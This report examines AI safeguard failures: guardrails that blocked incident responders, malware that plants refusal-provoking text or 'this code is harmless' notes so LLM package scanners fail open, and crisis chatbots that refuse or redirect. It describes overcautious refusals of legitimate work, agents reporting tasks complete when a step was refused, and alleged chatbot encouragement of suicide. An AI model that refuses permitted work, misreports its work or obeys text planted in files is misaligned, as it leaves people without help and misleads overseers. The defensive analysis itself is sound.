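Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In this case both would have submitted the same text, because the responders' evidence was the attacker's commands. A classifier trained to detect such commands will detect them in a log as well as in an attack.

The instruction that came with the log is some evidence of who is asking, since "Reconstruct the timeline" sounds like a defender's request. But an attacker may want the same analysis to learn which steps failed or what traces remain. Attackers can also disguise their aims with a defensive request, such as by asking a model to explain a failed exploit in enough detail to repair it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the simpler example of "find vulnerabilities in my code," which may come from a programmer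 who wants to fix the code or from someone who has stolen it and wants to break in.

Adding "I am responding to an incident" does not solve the problem, because attackers can type it as easily as defenders can. A statement helps a classifier only if honest people are much more likely to make it than dishonest ones. If 10% of the people who send a model live attack material are attackers, and they are as likely as the others to add that sentence, then 10% of the people who add it are attackers too.

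A provider can avoid the problem by checking what the model returns. A timeline of a past attack is much less useful to a criminal than a working exploit. Anthropic applies this idea to products that other companies build on its models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, and cannot prompt the model themselves. A log-analysis tool that accepted attack material and returned only a timeline and a list of stolen credentials would fit this reasoning. But it would have to be built and approved before the attack, and investigators often have questions that the tool's designers did not foresee.

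### The argument about guardrails

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and shared it with the providers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further. He wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that flag their account or refuse to examine malicious code. He recommended open models, which his company hosts.

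Sacks has a point about analysing attack logs. In the threshold formula, M (the harm of a missed activation) should include only harm that the attacker could not have caused anyway. If a free model can analyse a log well enough, a hosted model's refusal protects hardly anyone, and M is small. But the argument does not extend to tasks that the open models do badly. Hosted models that can find new flaws in well-defended software give an attacker a capability that GLM-5.2 may lack, so M can still be very large for requests to find such flaws.

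The break-in itself also counts against removing guardrails. OpenAI ran the models with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers because it wanted to measure the most they could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have detected what the models did to Hugging Face. If so, guardrails would have helped during the break-in, even though they did harm when they blocked the defenders that same week. Weakening guardrails for everyone would have solved only the defenders' problem.

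### Verified access

If a classifier cannot tell from the text who is asking, the provider can check separately. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April. In both, the provider relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work. They still may not use the models for things like data theft or extortion.

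Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic had approved by the afternoon. The approval gave the classifier information about the researcher that the request could not have provided, however it was worded.

In July, however, Anthropic's programme would have solved only part of Hugging Face's problem. It covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so an enrolled company could have expected fewer blocks from Opus and no change from Fable. In October Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer restrictions.

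| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

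Defense Access covers the work Hugging Face was trying to do. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users, so a company can give its whole security team access in advance, though some permitted work may still be blocked.

OpenAI has renamed its programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, but mostly on older models. For Blue users, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red relaxes them, and individuals cannot apply for it. A responder with Blue access must therefore choose between a current model that may refuse and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, that is less likely to refuse.

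After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for the right people or projects, and users of OpenAI's Codex app have to turn on a toggle that is off by default. A change to an API project can take 15 minutes to apply. The setup isn't difficult, but a team that discovers these steps during a break-in will lose time, so it makes sense to test the system beforehand with a few realistic attack logs.

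Verified defenders also complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a cut-down answer the next and a refusal on another, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. This makes a tool harder to plan around than one that always refuses, because a request that worked in a rehearsal may be refused during a real incident.

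These programmes also have a political drawback. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they let AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic says it may turn down organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. These restrictions will exclude some honest defenders.

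### An organisation that has not enrolled

Hugging Face joined Trusted Access only after the breach, when it was brought in by OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. A company that has not enrolled when an attack begins can still apply, but it may wait days for a reply. If Hugging Face had applied for Defense Access on Monday 13 July under Anthropic's current two-day target, it could have expected a reply on Wednesday. Under the target of seven business days that Anthropic had earlier this October, it could have expected one on Wednesday of the following week. The reply may also be a request for more information.

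The application is also harder to complete during a breach. Anthropic requires the organisation to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days, and will require stricter controls from 15 December. A company that has just lost control of its credentials may not be able to attest to this honestly. OpenAI requires individual applicants to own a physical security key. According to OpenAI, someone who has lost their means of signing in must wait 48 hours before they can recover the account, and support staff cannot override a failed verification.

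Neither company's help pages for these programmes describe an emergency route for an organisation under attack.

Without one, a successful programme can make things harder for the defenders outside it. Suppose that 900 defenders and 100 attackers send a model live attack material, and that one attacker passes verification. The pattern does not depend on these invented numbers.

| Share of defenders who enrol | Attackers among verified users | Attackers among unverified users |
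|---|---|---|
| None | No verified users | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Half | 1 of 451 (0.2%) | 99 of 549 (18%) |
| Nine in ten | 1 of 811 (0.1%) | 99 of 189 (52%) |

(The first row assumes that no attackers enrol either.) With the emergency figures used earlier, M = 100 and F = 50, a guardrail should block a request when the chance of danger exceeds about 33%. It should help an unverified user when half of the defenders have enrolled and refuse when nine in ten have. The remaining 90 defenders have done nothing suspicious, but they are in a group that most honest people have left. As enrolment rises, a provider has a sound statistical reason to be stricter with everyone else, so an emergency route becomes more important as the programme grows.

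Such a route would need evidence that is hard to fake, not just the user's word, because attackers would claim an emergency too. For example, a member of the provider's staff could call a known administrator at a long-standing customer and grant access for a few days, keeping the logs for later review. This is what the first section calls deferral, and it would have suited Hugging Face well, because the company was easy to identify and a phone call would have been a far smaller burden than a blocked investigation. However, the provider would have to keep staff available at weekends, and attackers would try to fool them.

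For now, the closest substitute is to use another company's access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of clients, who receive the finished work but never prompt the model. Each firm needs a separate approval for this, which Anthropic aims to process in about a week, but a firm that already has it can start as soon as a victim hires it. OpenAI has announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its models, and these may serve the same purpose.

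### Keeping a vetted model ready

Hugging Face advised organisations to choose a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure, and to vet it before an incident. Lee gives the same advice for SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee is not neutral, having co-written the post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published with a firsthand account from Hugging Face's responders. But the reasoning is sound, because a local model removes two dependencies that remain under verified access, the provider's classifier and a switch in someone else's system.

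A local model also keeps the evidence private. The attack log referred to stolen credentials, but because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, neither the credentials nor the attacker's data left them. By default, Anthropic's programme requires the provider to retain customers' data to check for misuse. This is reasonable for Anthropic but unattractive to a company whose secrets have just been stolen.

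Many security teams have reached the same conclusion. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, warns that restrictive models are slowing incident response. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to combine several models and host open-weight ones themselves. If many defenders leave hosted models, the guardrails on those models will do less good overall. The defenders will use models that no provider monitors for misuse, and attackers will make up a larger share of the remaining traffic, which again gives the provider a reason to tighten the threshold.

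The main obstacle is the size of GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model alone takes up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and more than 370 at half a byte. A regional hospital probably can't find that much hardware within hours, as a large technology company can. Smaller open models need less memory, but the hospital would have to test whether they can trace an attack across thousands of log entries. A small organisation may do better to sign a contract in advance with a response firm that has a local model and approved access to a hosted one, and to ask the firm to show that both will process a real attack log.

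## Code scanners that treat a refusal as a clean result

Programmers build most software partly from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Attackers sometimes put malicious code into a package, and anyone who installs it may run that code. Many development teams therefore have a language model read suspicious packages before installing them. In June 2026 two security companies, JFrog and Socket, found malware containing text that seemed designed to make such a model refuse. The refusal does damage only if a second program treats it as a sign that the package is safe.

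### How the scanner works and how attackers interfere

The scanner takes the text of a file, adds an instruction to look for malware, and sends both to an AI model. Another program reads the reply and either allows or stops the installation. Models are useful for this because they can often work out what code does even when attackers *obfuscate* it, scrambling it so that fixed rules do not recognise it. But the model receives the instruction and the file as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may follow text in the file that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

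Attackers usually use prompt injection to get a false "clean" verdict. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces text aimed at AI tools through 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a sentence telling any AI reading it that the script was harmless. Fetterman found the same sentence in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

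The June malware tried to keep the scanner from reaching a verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages and steals developers' credentials. The malicious code was ordinary, but the file also contained text resembling material that models decline to discuss. SC Media reports that related attacks had affected 473 package files across npm and PyPI since 1 June. The security company ESET has since found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

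A guardrail that reacts to such text activates falsely, because the scanner is only quoting the file and nobody is asking for help with anything dangerous. A guardrail also blocked the Hugging Face responders' evidence, but that evidence was real attack code, whereas an attacker who plants a file chooses what the guardrail will react to. The verified-access programmes for security professionals may not help, since they relax cybersecurity safeguards and the planted text can be about something else.

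### JFrog's comparison

Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude as a chatbot, through the API and in the Claude Code agent | Refusal every time |
| Gemini through the API | Refusal |
| Gemini as a chatbot | Analysis that caught the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Analysis that caught the malware and the planted text |
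| Qwen, an open-weight model, run locally | Analysis that caught the malware and the planted text |

Cohen watched the blocked replies as they were generated and saw the models point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail deleted the unfinished analysis and replaced it with a refusal. The models had understood the file, so a more capable model behind the same guardrail would have done no better.

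In a small study reported in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) put various kinds of irrelevant text into otherwise ordinary code and asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse it. In all seven tests, the model recognised the text as prompt injection or as code that does nothing.

Cohen tested one file at one point in time and warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails, so the table is a poor guide to which model to buy today. The difference between the two Gemini setups is likely to matter for longer. A team might get an excellent analysis of a suspicious file in a chat window and then build its scanner on the API, which may respond differently to the same file.

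### Why the receiving program matters

The malware gets through only if the receiving program also mishandles the refusal. Suppose its programmer writes the rule "stop the installation if the reply identifies malware, and otherwise continue". A refusal does not identify malware, so the installation continues. The rule "continue if the reply contains an explicit clean verdict, and otherwise stop" would stop it. Both rules produce the same result whenever the model gives a verdict, so a programmer who tests only with files the model doesn't refuse to analyse will never notice the difference.

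Under the first rule, the guardrail fails closed by withholding an answer, which makes the whole scanner fail open. The guardrail's designers could reasonably have considered a refusal the cautious result. In a chat window it usually is, because a person can see that the question wasn't answered.

Code scanners can easily mistake a refusal for a clean result because of how providers report refusals. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Refused requests in a batch also come back labelled "succeeded". According to Google Cloud, when a filter blocks a prompt to Gemini on its platform, the response gives the reason in a feedback field and omits the field that normally holds the answers. A program that counts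 the warnings in those answers could easily count zero.

Google's *Safety settings* says that a blocked request to a newer Google interface fails with an error instead. This is probably safer for careless programmers, because an unhandled error tends to stop a program. But a program that catches every error and carries on will still install the package. Checking for errors and refusal fields isn't enough, because when Claude itself declines, rather than a classifier blocking the request, the refusal arrives as ordinary text with no special marking.

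AI agents can hide a refusal further by adding another program between it and the person who needs to know about it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that an agent responding to a break-in may report the whole task as complete even though a step was refused, leaving the system exposed. This is the same mistake the scanners make, though the researchers did not test it with agents.

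### What to do with each outcome

The receiving program needs three outcomes instead of two.

| Outcome | When it applies | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Any examiner reports harmful code | Block the package, alert a person, and check whether any machine has already installed it |
| Clean | The model gives a complete, explicit verdict that it found nothing | Install only if checks that use no language model also pass |
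| No verdict | The reply is a refusal, an error, a time-out, empty or cut off | Hold the package, record the reason, and send the file to another examiner |

Even a clean verdict is not enough to allow installation, because prompt injection can produce a false one. ESET recommends that no language model have sole authority to declare code safe, and that missing output trigger further checks.

A testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already handles the third outcome in roughly this way. If a classifier declines a request, the tool can try other models in turn. If they all decline, it returns the refusal as a separate type of result and includes the policy area if the provider gives one.

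A refusal is some evidence that a package is malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company scans 100,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious. The guardrail refuses half of the malicious packages and 1% of the harmless ones. The scanner then gets 50 refusals on malicious packages and 999 on harmless ones, so about 5% of the refused packages are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all packages. If the scanner treats refusals as clean, it lets 50 malicious packages through, but if it treats them as malicious, it blocks 999 harmless ones.

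With M = 100 and F = 1, the threshold formula gives an expected harm of about 4.8 for installing a refused package and about 0.95 for blocking it. A second check is better than either if its own harm is less than about 0.95, which is slightly less than the harm of wrongly blocking one package. An automatic check that takes a few minutes should easily meet that condition.

Holding a package usually does little harm, because a developer can keep using the previous version for a day. A hold may also be enough on its own to keep out a malicious package. In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, Endor Labs reports that it quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication, so a scanner that held them for an hour would probably have kept them out. But when an update repairs a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, every hour of delay leaves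 the flaw open, so F is much larger and someone should review the package at once.

### What providers have fixed

Safeguards can affect ordinary users as well as code scanners. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) found in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* that attackers can provoke false activations to deny ordinary users an AI service.

Providers have mostly improved what happens after a guardrail fires. Anthropic's responses now name the policy area behind a classifier refusal, and most of its current models offer the same kind of optional fallback as Fable 5. These changes make a refusal easier to notice and sometimes produce an answer, but they do not stop planted text from triggering the guardrail. There is also no general fix for attacks on guardrails. Attackers can slow a guardrail down until the service fails, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that straightforward defences did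 not adequately solve this problem.

In October 2026 Fetterman reported that the best techniques for misleading AI analysis worked in about 35% of test runs. That figure includes false clean verdicts as well as refusals, so it does not measure how often text planted to trigger a refusal succeeds. Adding such text takes an attacker almost no effort, so a technique that works a third of the time is well worth using.

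### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to mark the file as data, which takes a few lines of code. The scanner puts the file in a clearly labelled block and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence to examine, never as instructions to follow. Both Cohen and Fetterman recommend the principle. It should help most against instructions to return a clean verdict. It probably does much less against provoked refusals, because the guardrail still processes the contents of the block, and in Cohen's blocked cases the model had already identified the content correctly.

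Warning the model does not always work either. In nine runs, Guzmán Lorenzo told Claude to check its reconstruction of scrambled code for misleading names, and Claude copied planted errors into its answer in all nine.

Adding a sentence that says the user is an authorised defender may even increase refusals. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a cybersecurity competition. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or a similar defensive context and 11.6% of the others. The two groups may have contained different kinds of request, but refusals in the first group fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claims of authorisation. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, but Guzmán Lorenzo found something similar in 2026. Claude refused none of five requests to unscramble a harmless program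 under the ordinary wording and all five when the request was framed as security work.

Another defence is to keep the checks that use no language model, since they cannot refuse. Socket's researchers, whom Schneier (2026) quotes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, write that the planted text "is not a magical bypass against static detection". Ordinary rules still recognise suspicious code. In Cohen's sample, a simple rule can catch a package that tried to run code during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and have no reason to run anything.

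Fixed rules are worse than models at interpreting obfuscated code, which is why teams added models. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. A *sandbox*, an isolated machine that runs the file and records what it does, can reveal behaviour that the code conceals. But it takes time and computing power, and some malware checks for signs of analysis. ESET reports that the group behind the Ukrainian attack checked for well-known analysis tools.

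A rule can also look for the planted text itself. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable for a model to react to it, so a scanner can always find it. Legitimate packages, such as collections of prompts for testing guardrails, may contain similar text. A match should therefore lead to closer inspection, and the decision to block the package should be based on the other evidence.

The most important defence is to send every refusal to a different model, a sandbox or a person. Anthropic warns that resending a request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and suggests trying another Claude model. That may not be enough here, because every Claude setup in Cohen's test refused. A model from another company, or one that the team runs itself, is less likely to have a guardrail triggered by the same text. Raising the reasoning setting is not a reliable alternative. Cisco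 Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on security work and found that higher settings sometimes gave weaker or blocked responses.

Bianco describes a gateway that detects refusals and passes the request to a smaller model under the team's own control. The team must then maintain two systems and make sure both interpret the request the same way. It can rent capacity for an unfiltered model instead of buying hardware, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may come with the provider's guardrails. The second model also receives the attacker's text, and even without a guardrail it can still follow an instruction in that text to call the file clean. Its verdict should be subject to the same additional checks as the first model's.

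Human review is the most expensive way to examine refusals. At 15 minutes each, the 1,049 refusals in the invented example would take about 262 hours. If automatic checks settle nine in ten of them, about 26 hours of work remain. Cisco Talos also notes that waiting for a person can give an attacker time to finish. This delay matters more during a break-in investigation than when a new package is on hold. An attacker can lengthen the queue by publishing many files that provoke refusals, so a team needs to know how many cases its reviewers can handle and to keep packages on hold when the queue is full.

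## Chatbots that refuse or redirect people in crisis

A suspicious software package can wait an hour for a second check, but a person who has just told a chatbot that they want to die may not be able to wait. They may also take the chatbot's response as a sign of whether anyone will help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites for that time.

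### What the safeguards do and what they assume

Developers use several automatic responses, often together. Each one works only if certain things are true of the person and the services around them.

| Response | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The person is safer without an answer, or has someone else to talk to |
| Hotline message | The number is right for the country, and the person is willing and able to call |
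| Switch to another model | The second model responds better, and the person accepts a change of tone |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | That person is reachable, safe to tell and likely to help |
| Review by the company's staff | They read the conversation in time and can do something useful about it |

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared the main developers' policies early this year. When a prompt very probably concerned self-harm, Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Anthropic had a classifier that triggered a crisis banner. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to offer a hotline and "grounding" exercises, such as naming five things one can see. Some companies passed cases of imminent danger to human reviewers, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none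 that connected users directly to human support or reported self-harm to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI gave users' privacy as its reason for not involving the police.

The hotline message depends most on where the user is. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 mental health chatbots with messages of increasing suicidal risk. Scienceline reports that 23 of them suggested emergency care, but 18 of those initially gave numbers for a different country. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of these numbers were American, and that only just over half of the apps could give the right one even after the researchers entered their location. Futurism found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave a phone number of the wrong length, which led to an automated error message. The largest developers have dealt with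 the simplest form of this problem. By August 2025, ChatGPT referred people to the 988 lifeline in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an international directory elsewhere.

Even a correct helpline number helps only the people who use it. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. About a third had turned to AI because they feared being judged, and about a third because they had no professional or friend to talk to at that moment. Since all the respondents had chosen AI, they probably like helplines less than most people do. But the researchers also cite evidence that showing referrals to people searching online does little to increase calls, although helplines reduce immediate risk for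 those who do call.

In the same survey, two in five respondents had turned to AI after something distressing in a relationship, such as a fight with their family. In a case like that, an alert to relatives could reach the person the user is afraid of.

Most alerts would also be false, because the danger is rare. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only about 13% of flags would be correct, even from a classifier as accurate as the one in the first section's example. Even a correct flag is a poor predictor of what someone will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within the next couple of years. An unneeded hotline message does little harm, while an unneeded alert exposes a private conversation.

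### How people experience a refusal

The first good evidence that these safeguards could harm people came from interviews. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most thought the chatbots had helped them, but guardrails had also disrupted the experience for a majority. An 18-year-old compared being rejected after showing strong emotion to having "lost your last chance to talk to people". A woman with depression told her chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and it had not helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional.

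Another participant could not understand why his messages had been flagged, and he began to avoid the subjects that seemed to trigger the flags. If false activations lead people to hide their distress, the classifier has less evidence for detecting when they are in real danger.

The chatbots in those interviews are now old. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025 and interviewed 16 of them. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. On average, then, participants expected a refusal to hurt a little at first and make no clear difference later, though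 individual ratings varied widely. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so typical refusals might score better.

In the interviews, one user described moving to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another would not call 988 for fear that the police would come to do a welfare check. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right. He considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care, though one worried that a bare phone number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

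*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that the psychological harm may increase the physical danger. That is plausible, particularly for someone who already feels like a burden to others, but it is a hypothesis that the paper does not test.

### Refusing questions that carry little risk

Chatbots can also refuse people who are in no danger. In a *Psychiatric Services* study, McBain and colleagues (2025) had clinicians grade 30 suicide-related questions from very low to very high risk. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Gemini gave direct answers least often, even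 to questions that carried little risk.

The safeguards worked badly on questions of intermediate risk. *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* (Associated Press, 2025) describes inconsistent replies to less extreme questions that could still harm people. Wrongly answering or wrongly refusing matters most for these questions. A refusal does little harm to a student looking for statistics, but someone asking how to support a suicidal friend may not get the advice they need that evening.

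Chatbots that declined to answer usually gave a generic suggestion to talk to a friend, a professional or a hotline, and ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The study tested small or older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its refusal rates do not describe current chatbots.

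### Deaths in which safeguards allegedly did too little

When a safeguard fails to activate, the result can be fatal. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. His father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing that the family believed Adam's death was avoidable, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

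The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports another suit, filed by a Canadian mother in June. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against technology companies, filed three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida has also sued the company. These are one side's allegations, and lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots fail this way. But if even a few of the allegations are accurate, M, the harm of a missed activation, is far larger than the hurt most people feel after a refusal.

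That justifies a low threshold only for responses that make people safer. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a woman who had confided only in ChatGPT. In a case like hers, nobody else is there to notice signs the chatbot misses, and if it breaks off, it ends the only conversation she is having about her distress.

The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide outright. But most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, and some did so in the same reply that urged the user to seek support. An evaluator who checked only for a hotline message would have counted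 such a reply as a success.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark in which trained psychologists held longer conversations with chatbots and found that the chatbots still had difficulty with less explicit signs of danger. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that the main chatbots had improved at handling explicit self-harm, but still rated the risk to teenagers who use them for support as "unacceptable".

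### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that, in tests, many models ignored a user's clear statement of being at high risk as soon as the user presented later questions as hypothetical.

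This is a serious gap in what the safeguards were designed to handle, because the people who talk to a chatbot for hours may be the ones most likely to be harmed. OpenAI has since worked on the problem. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because the models were likely to fail in them. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up gradually.

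Long conversations also make false activations more painful, and more likely even if the error rate per reply stays the same. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being a needless refusal and a separate 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Over 500 replies, the chance of at least one needless refusal is about 39%, and so is the chance of at least one dangerous reply.

By the time a chatbot refuses, the user may have come to rely on it. Tang and colleagues found that people experienced a refusal as a break in a relationship that the chatbot's warm, attentive style had encouraged. One man felt that he was "losing a friend". Designers who test a safeguard on single messages won't see this effect, because the tests don't include an established relationship between the user and the chatbot.

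Making the safeguard stricter as a conversation gets longer would therefore reduce one kind of harm and increase the other. It makes more sense to track the danger across the whole conversation and choose a response that does not require ending the conversation.

### Offering help without ending the conversation

The threshold formula shows why this kind of response is attractive. Suppose M = 100 and a hotline message prevents only a tenth of the harm, so the harm remaining after the safeguard acts (A) is 90. Adding the message to an otherwise normal answer does almost no harm to someone who was never in danger, so let F be 0.1. The chatbot should then add the message whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. If the chatbot gives the same message but also ends the conversation, F might be 5, and the threshold rises to about 33%. If people in danger are on average no better off after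 being cut off than with no safeguard, A reaches 100 and no probability of danger justifies ending the conversation.

The advantage of ending the conversation is that the chatbot can't give a dangerous answer later. The case for stopping is much stronger when the developer can't trust the model to respond safely for another hundred messages.

OpenAI continues the conversation but switches to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. These models are supposed to be better at the task than the one they replace, whereas a weaker model takes over when Fable 5's classifiers suspect misuse.

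The figures OpenAI published in October 2025 are encouraging. An automated grader judged that the new GPT-5 complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant answers in real traffic had fallen by 65%.

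These figures do not isolate the effect of switching models, because OpenAI introduced the new model and other safeguards in the same period. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, so it is unclear what the 91% should measure. People also notice the switch. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, said "the safety model" suddenly appeared in a conversation about prayer and told her it could not break curses, which she had not asked it to do.

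The most detailed evidence on current chatbots concerns what they do after a user turns down a suggestion to seek outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September. Each began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

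Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after it was refused. Out of ten refusals, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.6% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
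| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini's replies come close to the circle that the woman in the 2024 interviews described. Claude avoided that but dropped the recommendation after a single "no", although it raised it again after the change of subject in 76% of conversations. Claude also presented itself more often as the person's support, which could encourage someone to rely on it instead of on people. GPT-6 Sol combined all three behaviours most of the time. On this evidence, its approach looks the most sensible of the four, although Nepal and colleagues stress that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

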